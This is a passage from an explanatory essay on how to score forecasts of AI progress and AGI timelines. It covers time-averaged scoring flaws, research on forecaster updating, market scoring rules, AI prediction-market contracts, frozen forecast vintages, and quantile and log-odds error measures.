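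0.20(1 − p)² + ½ × 0.16(1 − p)² + ½ × 0.64p² = 0.28(1 − p)² + 0.32p²

which is lowest when p = 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.32) = 0.47. Someone who believes 36% gets the best expected score by saying 47%, because the first day counts double exactly when the answer turns out to be an early "yes".

Averaging over the two planned days, whatever happens, fixes this. The first day then always has a weight of one half, so the expression becomes 0.18(1 − p)² + 0.32p², and the best report is 0.18 / 0.50 = 0.36. The log score gives the same two answers.

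The distortion can be far larger on long questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, considered a year-long question about an event with a 10% chance of happening, all of it in the first two weeks. Averaging over the days actually open makes 74% the best opening forecast. More generally, if the event has a chance q and can happen only at the end of an opening fraction f of the planned time, the best report is q / (q + (1 − q)f). For a 1% chance confined to the first day of a two-year question, this gives 88%. (The paper prints 99.86%, which comes from mixing percentages and fractions.)

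Sempere and Lawsen showed that Good Judgment Open's rule had this flaw. They also found that the site's consensus on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office started suspiciously high and then fell. They doubted that anyone had inflated it on purpose, but people who treat their scores as feedback can pick up a bad habit without noticing.

Good Judgment said it already knew about the problem and had pointed it out to IARPA during the original tournament, but the other participants voted against correcting it. Its private platform for superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule. The public site's rules, dated June 2024, define participation as the share of "possible days" with a forecast standing. They don't specify whether the days after a question closes early count as possible, and the leaderboard score is still flawed unless they do.

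The flaw probably doesn't explain Good Judgment's success in the tournament. By its own account, its superforecasters' median forecast was 35% to 72% more accurate than any other research team's. Sempere and Lawsen thought exploiting the rule might have been worth 10% to 20%.

Metaculus avoids the problem by averaging up to the planned closing date and entering 0 for the time after the question resolves. Its own example is someone called Alex, who has a 20% chance of losing a job this week and, failing that, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. An honest Alex says 24% this week and 5% afterwards, while a dishonest Alex says 99% this week. If the platform averaged only over the time the question was open, honesty would earn an expected Baseline score of +36 and dishonesty +68. With the zeros included, honesty earns +56 and dishonesty +48. (Metaculus calls its correction "truncation",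 while Sempere and Lawsen use "truncate" for the uncorrected version.)

The correction has a drawback for AI questions in particular. If a question planned for 100 days resolves "yes" after ten, a forecaster who said 80% from the start gets about +7 instead of +68, and one who said 5% gets −33 instead of −332. AI milestones that arrive far ahead of their deadlines therefore have little effect on anyone's record, although they best distinguish forecasters who expected fast progress from those who didn't.

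Fixing the weights also can't make people care about points they will receive in the distant future. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on another platform, CSET-Foretell, about a question on antitrust lawsuits. A "yes" would bring many points soon, but a "no" would come only in about five years, when the forecaster expected not to care. Questions about AGI can stay open much longer.

### Whether accurate forecasters update more often

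A score that pushes people to keep revising is useful only if the revisions improve their forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues studied this using over 400,000 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project on almost 500 geopolitical questions. Half the questions lasted 81 days or less. Forecasters in this part of the tournament worked alone, could not see each other's numbers, and could revise whenever they liked. The main analysis covers the 515 people who changed their forecasts on at least ten questions.

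The researchers measured three habits separately:

- Frequency is the number of forecasts a person made per question, including the first.
- Size is the average change between one forecast and the next, in percentage points.
- Confirmation is the share of forecasts in which a person re-entered the number they already had.

Someone who said 25%, then 25% again, then 45% and then 9% would have a frequency of three, because the repeat counts only as a confirmation. The changes of 20 and 36 points have an average size of 28 points.

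The researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this with 50 different splits. People's habits were very stable. The correlation between a person's update frequency on the two halves was 0.98, compared with 0.75 for accuracy.

The most accurate forecasters updated often, made small changes and seldom re-entered an old number. The table shows the Brier scores that the researchers' model predicts for an untrained forecaster who is below or above average on one of these habits and average on the other two. Lower scores are better, and someone average on all three would score 0.36.

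| Habit | Below average | Predicted score | Above average | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1.1 forecasts per question | 0.39 | 2.8 forecasts per question | 0.33 |
| Size | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Confirmation | 1% of forecasts | 0.35 | 37% of forecasts | 0.37 |

When the researchers sorted people into four groups by how often and how much they changed their forecasts, those who made frequent, small changes averaged 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made rare, large ones.

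### Cause or sign of skill

Small changes seem to be mainly a sign of skill. People who made them had more accurate first forecasts, so they had less to correct later. When everyone's forecasts were recalculated with updates 30% smaller, the final forecasts became about 4% less accurate. Making the updates 20% to 30% larger improved the final forecasts by 0.3%. Most people were reacting slightly too little to news, and advice to move in small steps would have made this worse.

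Frequent updating is a more plausible cause of accuracy. Frequent updaters' first forecasts were no better than anyone else's, but they became more accurate than other forecasters as the question went on. You would expect this if they were taking in news that others missed.

Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, though. The study used daily averages and carried old forecasts forward, so anyone who never came back to a question was still scored on an outdated number. Frequent updaters also knew more about politics, scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking, logged in more often and clicked on more news links than other forecasters. Their forecasts were more accurate even when compared with others made at the same point in a question's life and at the same place in each person's sequence of forecasts.

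The study also randomly assigned about half of the participants to roughly an hour of training, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, combine several sources and update on new information. The training improved accuracy by about 8% to 10% in each of the four seasons. Trained forecasters' changes were 12% smaller, averaging 19 points instead of 22. They also updated about 15% more often, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.075).

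In a statistical analysis of how the training worked, smaller changes to forecasts accounted for 29% of its benefit and more frequent updates for 17%, although the uncertainty range for the second figure included zero. Because the training was randomly assigned, the gain in accuracy can be attributed to it, but not specifically to the new updating habits, since nobody assigned people to update more or less often. Starting from past frequencies might have improved people's first forecasts, which then needed smaller corrections. A better test would be to remind a random half of forecasters to revisit their questions every week, then compare both halves' standing forecasts on the same dates.

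More frequent updating also seems to bring diminishing returns. The average person in the main analysis made only two forecasts per question, while superforecasters made about five, with an average change of 11 points. In a separate analysis of 175 superforecasters, small changes were as strongly associated with accuracy as in the main analysis, but the association between update frequency and accuracy was a third weaker and may have been due to chance. These results support revising a forecast a few times over a three-month question much more than they support revising it every day.

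### Whether the finding applies to AI

The AI questions most like those in the tournament are short-term ones, such as what the best benchmark score or METR's time horizon will be at the end of the year. They resolve within months, and relevant news arrives throughout. People who check such questions regularly will probably do better on them.

Questions about AGI are a harder case because they may not resolve for decades. The Good Judgment researchers had a related problem, which Atanasov describes in Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*. They needed at least nine months of results to identify superforecasters, so they looked for earlier clues and found one in how people updated their forecasts. That clue has been shown to work only on questions that resolved quickly, so it may not identify good AGI forecasters before the answer is known.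 Someone could update diligently on AGI for ten years from a mistaken starting point.

AI news also tends to arrive in larger pieces. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where large shifts are common, as in clinical drug trials, where data come out rarely and each release is very informative. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, for example, brought Kokotajlo's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher forward by about a year or more. A forecaster who always revised in small steps would have taken too long to respond.

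The researchers thought sudden events were unlikely to overturn their findings, since the tournament had covered the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis. However, in 73% of the questions they could classify, timing mattered and the status quo held, which usually meant the event had not happened by the deadline. On the remaining questions, the link between small changes and accuracy fell by about two thirds and was no longer statistically significant, while the link between frequent updates and accuracy hardly weakened. AI milestones have often arrived on time or early in recent years, so frequent updates are more likely than small ones to remain a sign of accuracy.

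The study also offers no evidence on whether fixing a forecasting model more often leads to better forecasts, because the tournament's forecasters were mostly adjusting their own judgements as news came in. Many of the largest changes to predicted AI dates in 2025 came from people fixing their models.

### Rewarding people with time to spare

A score that counts every day favours people who have time to follow the news. Someone with excellent judgement and a demanding job may lose to someone with average judgement who checks the site every morning. Metaculus acknowledges that people who forget to update may score poorly because they lacked time, and that this makes superior judgement harder to measure and reward.

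The effect can be large even when there is no news. In the Moon-landing question, with a 50% chance, four years left and a steady risk, someone who forecasts 50% and never updates it gets a Baseline score of 0 whatever happens. Suppose someone else knows nothing more but lowers their forecast as time passes. If the event never happens, their score climbs steadily from 0 to 100 and averages +50. Including the cases where the event does happen, their expected score is about +13, the same as the average that Metaculus reported for its yes-or-no questions. A platform could remove this advantage by letting people submit a forecast that falls automatically until they change it.

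Answering more questions also helps. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that an AI bot ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which put it in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd against just the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Everyone who beat the bot must therefore have been among those 54, and most of the people below it had skipped at least a quarter of the questions.

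Metaculus' main reply is that it is trying to supply a current forecast, and keeping one current takes work. An excellent forecast from last spring is of limited use to someone deciding today. On this view, the score should also reward the time people spend updating.

Metaculus has also tried to recognise different kinds of forecaster by using two leaderboards. One ranks people by the sum of their Baseline scores, which favours those who answer many questions. The other ranks them by their average Peer score, which favours careful work on a few. The second leaderboard treats anyone with fewer than 40 questions as having scored 0 on the missing ones, to keep lucky beginners off the top. It still helps people who can follow only a few questions closely. Neither leaderboard helps someone who makes one good forecast and never returns, because both kinds of score are averaged over time.

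For those people, Metaculus has suggested a leaderboard that would count only the forecast in place either a tenth of the way through a question or at the end of an opening period when the crowd's forecast is hidden. It now has "spot" scores, which use the forecast in place at a single moment. Its regular tournaments for AI bots don't require updates. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* reports that in one season each question stayed open for only an hour and a half. Bots in its Market Pulse tournament, however, have to update continuously.

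Good Judgment Open is stricter and doesn't let people withdraw a forecast, because they would withdraw the ones that were going badly. It encourages them to keep updating instead, but a forecast they abandon keeps counting against them until the question closes.

Free time seems to explain only part of the differences between forecasters in the tournament data. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who attempted more questions were no more accurate on average. Re-entering an old forecast takes effort too, and people who did it often were less accurate. People who made small changes were more accurate without being more active overall. Frequent updating best predicted the accuracy of someone's final forecast, but it was closely tied to logging in and reading news.

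## The case for paying for each revision's improvement

Traders in a prediction market make money by moving the market's forecast in the right direction, and earn nothing for logging in every morning or agreeing with the current price. Supporters of this approach think scores should likewise reward information that the previous forecast lacked, so they would score each revision by how much it improves on the forecast before it.

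If a hundred forecasters read the same news and enter the same number, a time-averaged score rewards each of them separately, while a market pays for that news once, mostly to whoever acts on it first.

Markets have a good record on questions that resolve soon. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) cites a US election market that beat opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. Internal markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official printer sales forecasts six times out of eight, even though the official forecasters could see the market prices first.

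An ordinary market needs at least two people who want to bet on the same thing. If only one person knows anything about an event, and everyone else realizes they don't, nobody will bet against that person and the price will never reflect the information. Traders can also win only what other traders lose, so a sensible person should hesitate to bet against a stranger who may know more. Hanson designed the market scoring rule to solve both problems by having a sponsor pay for the information.

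### How a market scoring rule works

The rule has three steps:

1. The sponsor chooses a proper scoring rule, S, and publishes an opening forecast.
2. Anyone may replace the current forecast, p, with a new one, r, at any time. They deposit enough money to cover the most they could lose.
3. At resolution, each person who made a revision receives S(r) − S(p), or pays if the amount is negative.

In effect, each new forecaster receives the score for their own forecast and pays the score for the previous one. They can't change the previous forecast, p, so they can affect only their own score, S(r). Because S is proper, they expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Anyone who disagrees with the current forecast therefore expects to profit from correcting it.

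Suppose S is the log score in base 2 and the sponsor opens at 0.3. Four people then enter forecasts.

| Revision | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | +1.00 | −0.81 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | +0.42 | −1.00 |
| 0.8 to 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 0.5 | −0.68 | +1.32 |
| Total | +0.74 | −0.49 |

The first payment is log₂ 0.6 − log₂ 0.3 = log₂ 2 = 1. The third person repeats the current number and earns nothing. If the event happens, the fourth person loses, because 0.5 was a worse forecast than 0.8.

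The payments telescope. Every forecast between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is

S(last forecast) − S(opening forecast).

If revisions raise the probability given to the actual outcome from 0.3 to 0.5, the sponsor pays a total of log₂ 0.5 − log₂ 0.3 = 0.74. The total is the same whether the forecast gets there in one revision or a thousand. If the crowd makes the forecast worse, the sponsor collects money.

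The sponsor pays most when the last forecast is certain and correct. If the opening forecast was 0.3, the sponsor then pays 1.74 if the event happens and 0.51 if it does not. If 0.3 was the right opening forecast, the sponsor pays 0.88 on average, which is the entropy of that forecast, a measure of its uncertainty. Hanson (2007) points out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that sponsors minimise their expected cost by opening at their own honest estimate. A sponsor who chooses the opening forecast carelessly gives a windfall to the first person who corrects it.

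### The logarithmic version as a market

A sponsor can run the logarithmic rule as an automated trader that sells shares, each of which pays $1 if the event happens. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) gives the cost function for a yes-or-no question. With an opening price of 50 cents, it is

C(q) = b ln(e^(q/b) + 1)

where q is the number of shares sold so far and b is an amount that the sponsor chooses. Someone who buys x shares pays C(q + x) − C(q). The price of the next small fraction of a share is e^(q/b) / (e^(q/b) + 1), and this price is the current forecast.

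If b is $100, a trader who wants to move the forecast from 50% to 60% must buy about 40.5 shares, which cost $22.31. If the event happens, the trader profits by $18.23, which is 100 × ln(0.6/0.5). If not, the trader loses the $22.31, which is −100 × ln(0.4/0.5). Buying the shares therefore has the same result as revising the forecast under the log score.

With n possible outcomes and equal opening prices, the sponsor can lose at most b ln n, as *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains. For a yes-or-no question with b = $100, the limit is $69.31, even if every trader already knows the answer.

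The choice of b also determines how much the sponsor pays for information. Suppose the forecast is 50%, and an unpublished test result would move anyone who saw it to 80% or 20% with equal chance. Learning the result first is worth an average of $19.27 when b is $100. A researcher who needs a day to run the test probably won't do it for that amount. Raising b to $10,000 makes the result worth $1,927, but the sponsor could then lose up to $6,931. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* derives the general rule that the expected profit from learning a fact is proportional to b and to how much the fact reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

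The rule has had practical use. Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, in *SciCast*, describe a market in science and technology forecasts that IARPA supported.

### Limits of the rule

When only one person is forecasting, the telescoping sum gives them no incentive to revise early. Their payments add up to the score of their last forecast minus the score of the opening one, because the scores in between cancel. A research group that revised its AGI date every quarter would earn the same as one that waited until the day before resolution to give the same final forecast. Forecasters revise promptly under this rule because a rival might make the same correction first and be paid for it. A time-averaged score rewards an early correction even without rivals.

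A sponsor can address this by paying less for information that arrives late. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014) studies such markets and shows that the limit on the sponsor's loss still holds.

The guarantee of honesty also applies only to traders who care about their average winnings and consider only their next trade. Someone who plans to trade twice might push the price the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and profit from correcting it. When a question has several possible answers, such as which company will have the best model, a trader with too little money to move the prices all the way to what they believe may not move them straight towards it. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (Fortnow and Sami, 2012) proved that, under reasonable conditions, no market scoring rule always avoids this.

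### AI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, use order books instead. Traders post the prices at which they will buy or sell shares that pay $1, and a trade takes place when two offers match. Nobody pays S(r) − S(p). A trader's profit comes from other traders and depends on how many shares the trader bought and at what price. Someone who corrects a large error may earn little if few people were offering to trade at the wrong price.

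The two exchanges offer contracts on which company will have the leading model each month, and on when OpenAI will reach AGI. The volumes below come from Solflare, a crypto wallet that lists Kalshi contracts, and from Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, a page of Polymarket trading data. Volume includes every trade, so it can be much larger than the amount at stake at any one time.

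| Contract | Exchange | Date of figure | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has the best model at the end of June 2026 | Polymarket | June 2026 | $1.82 million |
| Top AI model in January 2026 | Kalshi | January 2026 | $1.12 million |
| Best AI at the end of 2026 | Kalshi | January 2026 | $509,000 |
| When OpenAI will achieve AGI | Kalshi | January 2026 | $507,000 |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Polymarket | June 2026 | $78,000 |

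Prices on which company will have the leading AI model have swung widely. In December 2025, Polymarket traders gave Google a 65% chance of leading at the end of June 2026, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*. By mid-June they gave Anthropic 85%. In October Google was the favourite again, with a 70% chance of leading that month, against Anthropic's 23% (吳, 2026, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*).

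Kalshi's year-end contract moved just as far. In January its traders gave Google's Gemini a 51% chance of being the best AI at the end of 2026 and xAI's Grok a 24% chance. By April, Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?* showed Anthropic's Claude at 51% and Gemini at 26%.

The earlier prices may have been reasonable despite these swings. One new model can change the leader overnight, and an outcome with a 65% chance should not happen about a third of the time. A new contract resolves every month, so anyone can check over a few years whether the 65% forecasts come true about 65% of the time, which isn't possible with contracts on AGI.

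### The effect of interest on distant questions

At 4% interest, $1 in four years is worth 1/1.04⁴, or about $0.85, today. If an exchange pays no interest, nobody should pay more than $0.85 for a share that is certain to pay $1 in four years. Anyone who read that price as a probability would infer a 15% chance of failure when there is none.

The effect can leave prices too high as well as too low, because people who bet on "no" also have to wait. Suppose everyone believes an event has a 50% chance. A "yes" share and a "no" share are then each worth about 43 cents today. Buying "yes" makes sense only if it costs less than 43 cents, and buying "no" makes sense only if "yes" costs more than 57 cents. Between those prices, nobody has a reason to trade, so the price can stay away from 50 cents even though everyone believes the chance is 50%.

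In January 2026, Kalshi traders gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would achieve AGI before 2030, about four years away. On an exchange that paid no interest, a price of 40 cents would be consistent with any belief from about 30% to 47%. The range is somewhat narrower if "yes" can pay out early. For unlikely events, the error is mostly overestimation. If the true chance is 1%, the price could be as high as 15 cents without making it worthwhile to bet against the event.

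A market scoring rule has the same problem, because traders must leave deposits until resolution. Suppose a trader believes the probability is 60% and the current forecast is 55%. In the base-2 example, correcting the forecast has an expected profit of 0.007 but requires a deposit of 0.17, which would have earned 0.029 in interest over four years. Moving the forecast from 30% to 60% would still be worthwhile, with an expected profit of 0.28 against 0.14 of lost interest. Distant questions therefore discourage the kind of small corrections that the most accurate forecasters in the Good Judgment tournament tended to make.

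An exchange can remove most of this distortion by paying interest on deposits. The buyers of a "yes" share and a "no" share together put up about $1, which the exchange can invest until resolution and return with the earnings. Some traders will still want more than the standard rate. Someone who expects AGI soon may think AI stocks will earn far more than 4% a year, and so keep their money out of the AGI market, even though the price should reflect their opinion.

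### Thin trading and noisy prices

The AGI contract on Polymarket had attracted 504 traders by June 2026 and had $9,139 of liquidity, the money available to trade against. Small markets like this are common. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* counts 2,821 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks such as wars and bank failures. Together they had $3.8 billion in volume, but the median contract had only $82,000.

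When few people trade, one person's bet can be mistaken for news. In the automated market with b = $100, a purchase of $22.31 raised the forecast by ten points. A sponsor can make prices steadier by choosing a larger b, but may have to pay more. An order book has no such setting, so the steadiness of its prices depends on how many people trade. Automated traders may help, since Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people who run AI forecasting systems say they made money on both exchanges.

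A prediction market can show several different probabilities at the same moment. On 4 November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered "yes" shares in a valuation of $1.50–1.75 trillion for 68.3 cents and "no" shares for 37.3 cents. Buying "no" at that price is like selling "yes" for 62.7 cents, so the prices were consistent with any probability between about 63% and 68%. The page showed the chance as 65.5%, 68% and 62.8% in different places. A reporter who compared two of these numbers could announce a five-point change when the market hadn't moved.

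News outlets often leave out the details readers need to judge a prediction market's price. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) told investors that the figure carried weight because it reflected "actual dollars at risk", but did not report how many dollars or what would count as the bubble bursting. An average price over a week, reported with the trading volume and the gap between buying and selling prices, would be more informative than the price of the latest trade.

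### What the contracts measure

A contract's wording can matter as much as its price. Polymarket's AGI contract pays if OpenAI or an official representative announces that OpenAI has created AGI. A loose marketing claim could settle it at "yes" without any new ability, and it would settle at "no" if a company built AGI but avoided the word. The rules also let the exchange rely on "a consensus of credible reporting", so an ambiguous statement from an executive could cause a dispute.

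Kalshi's year-end contract, titled "Best AI", avoids most arguments of this kind by using LM Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. The rules specify which display setting to use and how to break ties. This makes the contract easy to settle, but the result is narrower than the title suggests.

Precise rules can also make prices harder to interpret. Kalshi lists nine contracts on which company will top LiveBench's coding leaderboard on 31 December 2026. If a company without its own contract wins, all nine pay nothing. A panel of eight experts gave that a 9.5% chance, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. By the panel's estimate, fair prices for the nine contracts would add up to about 90 cents rather than a dollar.

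The panel also gave Anthropic a 35% chance when traders were bidding almost 60 cents for "yes". Anyone who trusted the panel could have bought "no" for about 40 cents and expected 65 cents back within about four months. The gap could mean that traders doubted the panel or that too few people were trading to close it, and the price alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Shorter linked questions

Another way to handle distant questions is to break them into parts that resolve sooner. Suppose forecasters give a 60% chance that METR's time horizon will pass some threshold by the end of 2027. They give AGI by 2030 a 50% chance if the time horizon passes it and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall forecast for AGI is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34%. Someone who knows METR's tests well can correct the 60% and be paid when that question resolves, instead of waiting until 2030.

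The logarithmic rule suits such chains. Hanson proved that a bet on AGI, conditional on the threshold, leaves the forecast for the threshold itself unchanged. Specialists can therefore revise the part they understand without changing the others. If b stays the same, covering every combination of the questions also costs the sponsor no more than covering each question separately.

The 50% and 10% still can't be scored until 2030, though, and much of the disagreement about AI dates concerns numbers like these. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, for example, have METR's measurements but must guess what time horizon an AI would need to be an Automated Coder. Scoring them on a question about next year's time horizon would reward them for predicting the measurement, but it would not settle what the measurement implies about AGI.

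## The case for freezing forecasts and scoring them at fixed dates

In the summer of 2025, the experts on the LEAP panel gave a median forecast that AI would score 75% by the end of 2030 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. By September 2026, the best AI had scored 94%. Some panellists had probably changed their minds by then, but their original forecasts are still on record, so anyone can check how far off they were.

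Supporters of frozen forecasts want more records like this. Forecasters answer on a set day, and the organisers keep every answer unchanged. Each set of forecasts recorded at one time, called a vintage, gets its own score. Forecasters who change their minds create a new vintage without altering the old one.

Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's monthly surveys contain five or six questions and that panellists can edit their answers only for a short time. Because everyone answers at about the same time, nobody gains by checking the news every morning or by joining a question late, when it has become easier. The panel plans to repeat some questions once a year.

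Fixed dates also show when a forecaster was right, which an average over a question's days leaves out, as Murmann and Beisemann point out.

Some public registers apply the same idea to yearly predictions. The State of AI Report, by the investor Nathan Benaich, publishes predictions each autumn and grades them a year later. In the latest round, two predictions were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. One of the report's nine new predictions is simply "AGI 2027". The report doesn't define AGI, and Lee asks how anyone will grade the prediction a year later.

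### Comparing errors by lead time

Lead time is the time between a forecast and the date it is about. If a group of questions all resolve on 31 December, an evaluator can record the forecasts that stood on 1 January, 1 July and 1 October and average the errors for each date. These averages show a forecaster's typical error at lead times of 12, 6 and 3 months.

Forecast errors should shrink as the resolution date approaches. A forecaster could always repeat January's number in October, so if the October forecasts are no more accurate on average than the January ones, nine months of revisions added no useful information. A sensible revision can still make a single forecast worse through bad luck, so this comparison needs many questions.

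Forecasts on one FrontierMath question became more accurate over time, as expected. An early copy of Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median of 65.7%, and the last estimate Metaculus displayed was 42.4%. The outcome was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, so the error fell from 25 percentage points to less than 2.

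This doesn't prove that the forecasters were skilful, because late in the year anyone could look up the best score so far and guess that it would not rise much further. A stricter test compares forecasters with a simple rule applied on the same dates. The figures below are invented.

| Lead time | Forecaster's average error | Error from assuming today's best score won't change |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 18 points | 30 points |
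| 6 months | 12 points | 14 points |
| 3 months | 8 points | 6 points |

This forecaster's error shrank at every step. It was smaller than the simple rule's error in January but larger by October.

The comparison must also use the same questions at every lead time. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a website for amateur forecasters. Predictions made less than a year ahead had an average Brier score of 0.162, while those made more than five years ahead had a better score, 0.140, probably because the long-range questions were easier.

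For example, suppose a hard question opens six months before it resolves, and the forecast made then gets a Brier score of 0.25. The forecast on an easy question scores 0.10 three years ahead and 0.02 six months ahead. The average score is 0.10 at three years and 0.135 at six months, so forecasts seem to get worse as the date approaches, even though the only forecast that anyone revised got much better. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

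### Scoring a range

For quantities such as benchmark scores, LEAP asks for three numbers: the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. It scores each with the quantile loss, also known as pinball loss. If the quantile is τ, the forecast is q and the outcome is y, the loss is

τ(y − q) if the outcome is at or above the forecast, and

(1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below.

A lower score is better. For the 25% quantile, each point by which the forecast was too low adds 0.25 to the score, and each point by which it was too high adds 0.75. Forecasters can't expect to improve their score by moving the number away from their honest estimate. Raising it by a point has a 25% chance of adding 0.75 and a 75% chance of subtracting 0.25, which average out to zero.

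The early Metaculus forecast for FrontierMath was too high at all three quantiles, given the outcome of 40.7%.

| Quantile | Forecast | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.0% | 0.75 × 11.3 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 65.7% | 0.50 × 25.0 | 12.5 |
| 75% | 78.5% | 0.25 × 37.8 | 9.4 |
| Total | | | 30.4 |

Someone with the same median but a narrower range, from 62% to 69%, would have lost 35.6. Someone who gave 30%, 40% and 50% would have lost about 5.

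The continuous ranked probability score extends this to the whole distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecaster gave to an outcome of x or less. The score is

∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise. It equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantiles. If the Metaculus forecast was roughly bell-shaped, it scored about 16 points. A forecaster who was certain of 65.7% would have scored 25.

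The score is in the units of the question, so you can't average 16 percentage points with two hours of time horizon. LEAP rescales scores before comparing them. Nane and Cooke's *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* introduces a version that doesn't depend on the units.

A good score can also hide a consistent bias. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* tested several measures on simulated biased estimates and concluded that the continuous ranked probability score overlooks important biases. Counting where outcomes fall is a useful additional check. Over many questions, about a quarter should fall below the 25% quantile and a quarter above the 75% quantile.

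### Percentage points or log-odds

The scale used to measure errors in forecasts of a benchmark score can change which forecaster wins. Suppose one forecaster predicts a best score of 80%, another predicts 97%, and the result is 90%. In percentage points, the second forecaster is closer, missing by 7 points rather than 10. But in log-odds, which is ln(p / (1 − p)) for a score of p, the first is closer, missing by 0.81 rather than 1.28.

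On a log-odds scale, a percentage point counts for more near the top or bottom of a test than in the middle. Going from 80% to 90% halves the number of wrong answers, and going from 90% to 97% removes 70% of the rest. Todd admits overlooking that, on a steady trend, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

The table compares five real misses. Three come from a survey, analysed by Epoch AI, that asked 421 people to forecast the best scores at the end of 2025. Cybench tests hacking skills, OSWorld tests simple computer use, and SWE-bench Verified tests the repair of real software. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* provides the LiveCodeBench forecast, which was LEAP's median expert forecast for 2026 on hard programming problems.

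| Test | Forecast | Outcome | Miss in points | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (early Metaculus) | 65.7% | 40.7% | 25.0 | 1.03 |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 20.0 | 1.03 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% | At least 33% | At least 19.0 | At least 1.11 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 0.55 |

The Metaculus miss is the largest of the five in points, but LEAP's is the largest in log-odds. The SWE-bench miss is little more than half the size of the OSWorld miss in points, but almost the same size in log-odds.

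Organisers should choose the scale before they know the outcome. Percentage points are easier to explain. Log-odds suit benchmarks where results rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, but they exaggerate small differences near 100%, where a few faulty test questions can decide a forecast's score. With pinball loss, forecasters can expect to score best on either scale by reporting the quantiles they actually believe.

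Revenue has no upper limit, so ratios work better. The same survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Revenue had grown about 4.8-fold that year, so the forecast was roughly five months behind. An official may find "five months behind" more useful than either "$14 billion too low" or "47% too low".

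### Scoring AGI dates before AGI arrives

Organisers can start scoring a forecast of when something will happen before it happens. They fix a list of years in advance, take the probability that each frozen version of the forecast gave to the event happening by the end of each year, and score that probability when the year ends.

Manifold, a play-money prediction market, had a question called *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*. In an early copy, 2028 had the highest probability, and in a later copy, 2026 did. AI passed 80% in 2026.

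| By the end of | Early copy | Later copy | Had it happened? | Brier score, early | Brier score, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5.2% | 16.2% | No | 0.003 | 0.026 |
| 2026 | 20.2% | 57.2% | Yes | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2027 | 42.2% | 83.2% | Yes | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 2028 | 69.2% | 92.2% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.01 |

At the end of 2025 the early forecast was ahead, because it had given less probability to an early arrival. By the end of 2026 the later forecast was ahead. Adding up the scores for 2025 to 2030 gives a ranked probability score of 1.08 years for the early forecast and 0.25 years for the later one. Leaving out the years after the event would give the score the same flaw as time-averaging that stops when a question closes.

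Some AGI forecasts can already be scored this way. In 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus' easier AGI question was January 2026, which means a 50% chance by then. The question was still open in mid-2026, so the 2023 forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 for January 2026. The 2022 forecast, with a median of 2042, surely scores better for that date but may score much worse for later ones.

Published medians and quartiles often can't be scored for years. LEAP's experts gave AGI a 25% chance by 2039, or roughly 20% without the condition attached to their dates, according to figures from the Forecasting Research Institute. Graders therefore have nothing to score from the quartiles for 13 years. Asking panellists for a probability by the end of 2027, 2028 and so on would give graders a forecast to score each year.

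Graders also need to track the conditions attached to a forecast. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If a government does slow it down, graders should set aside the forecasts for the years affected instead of counting them as misses.

### How little one outcome tells

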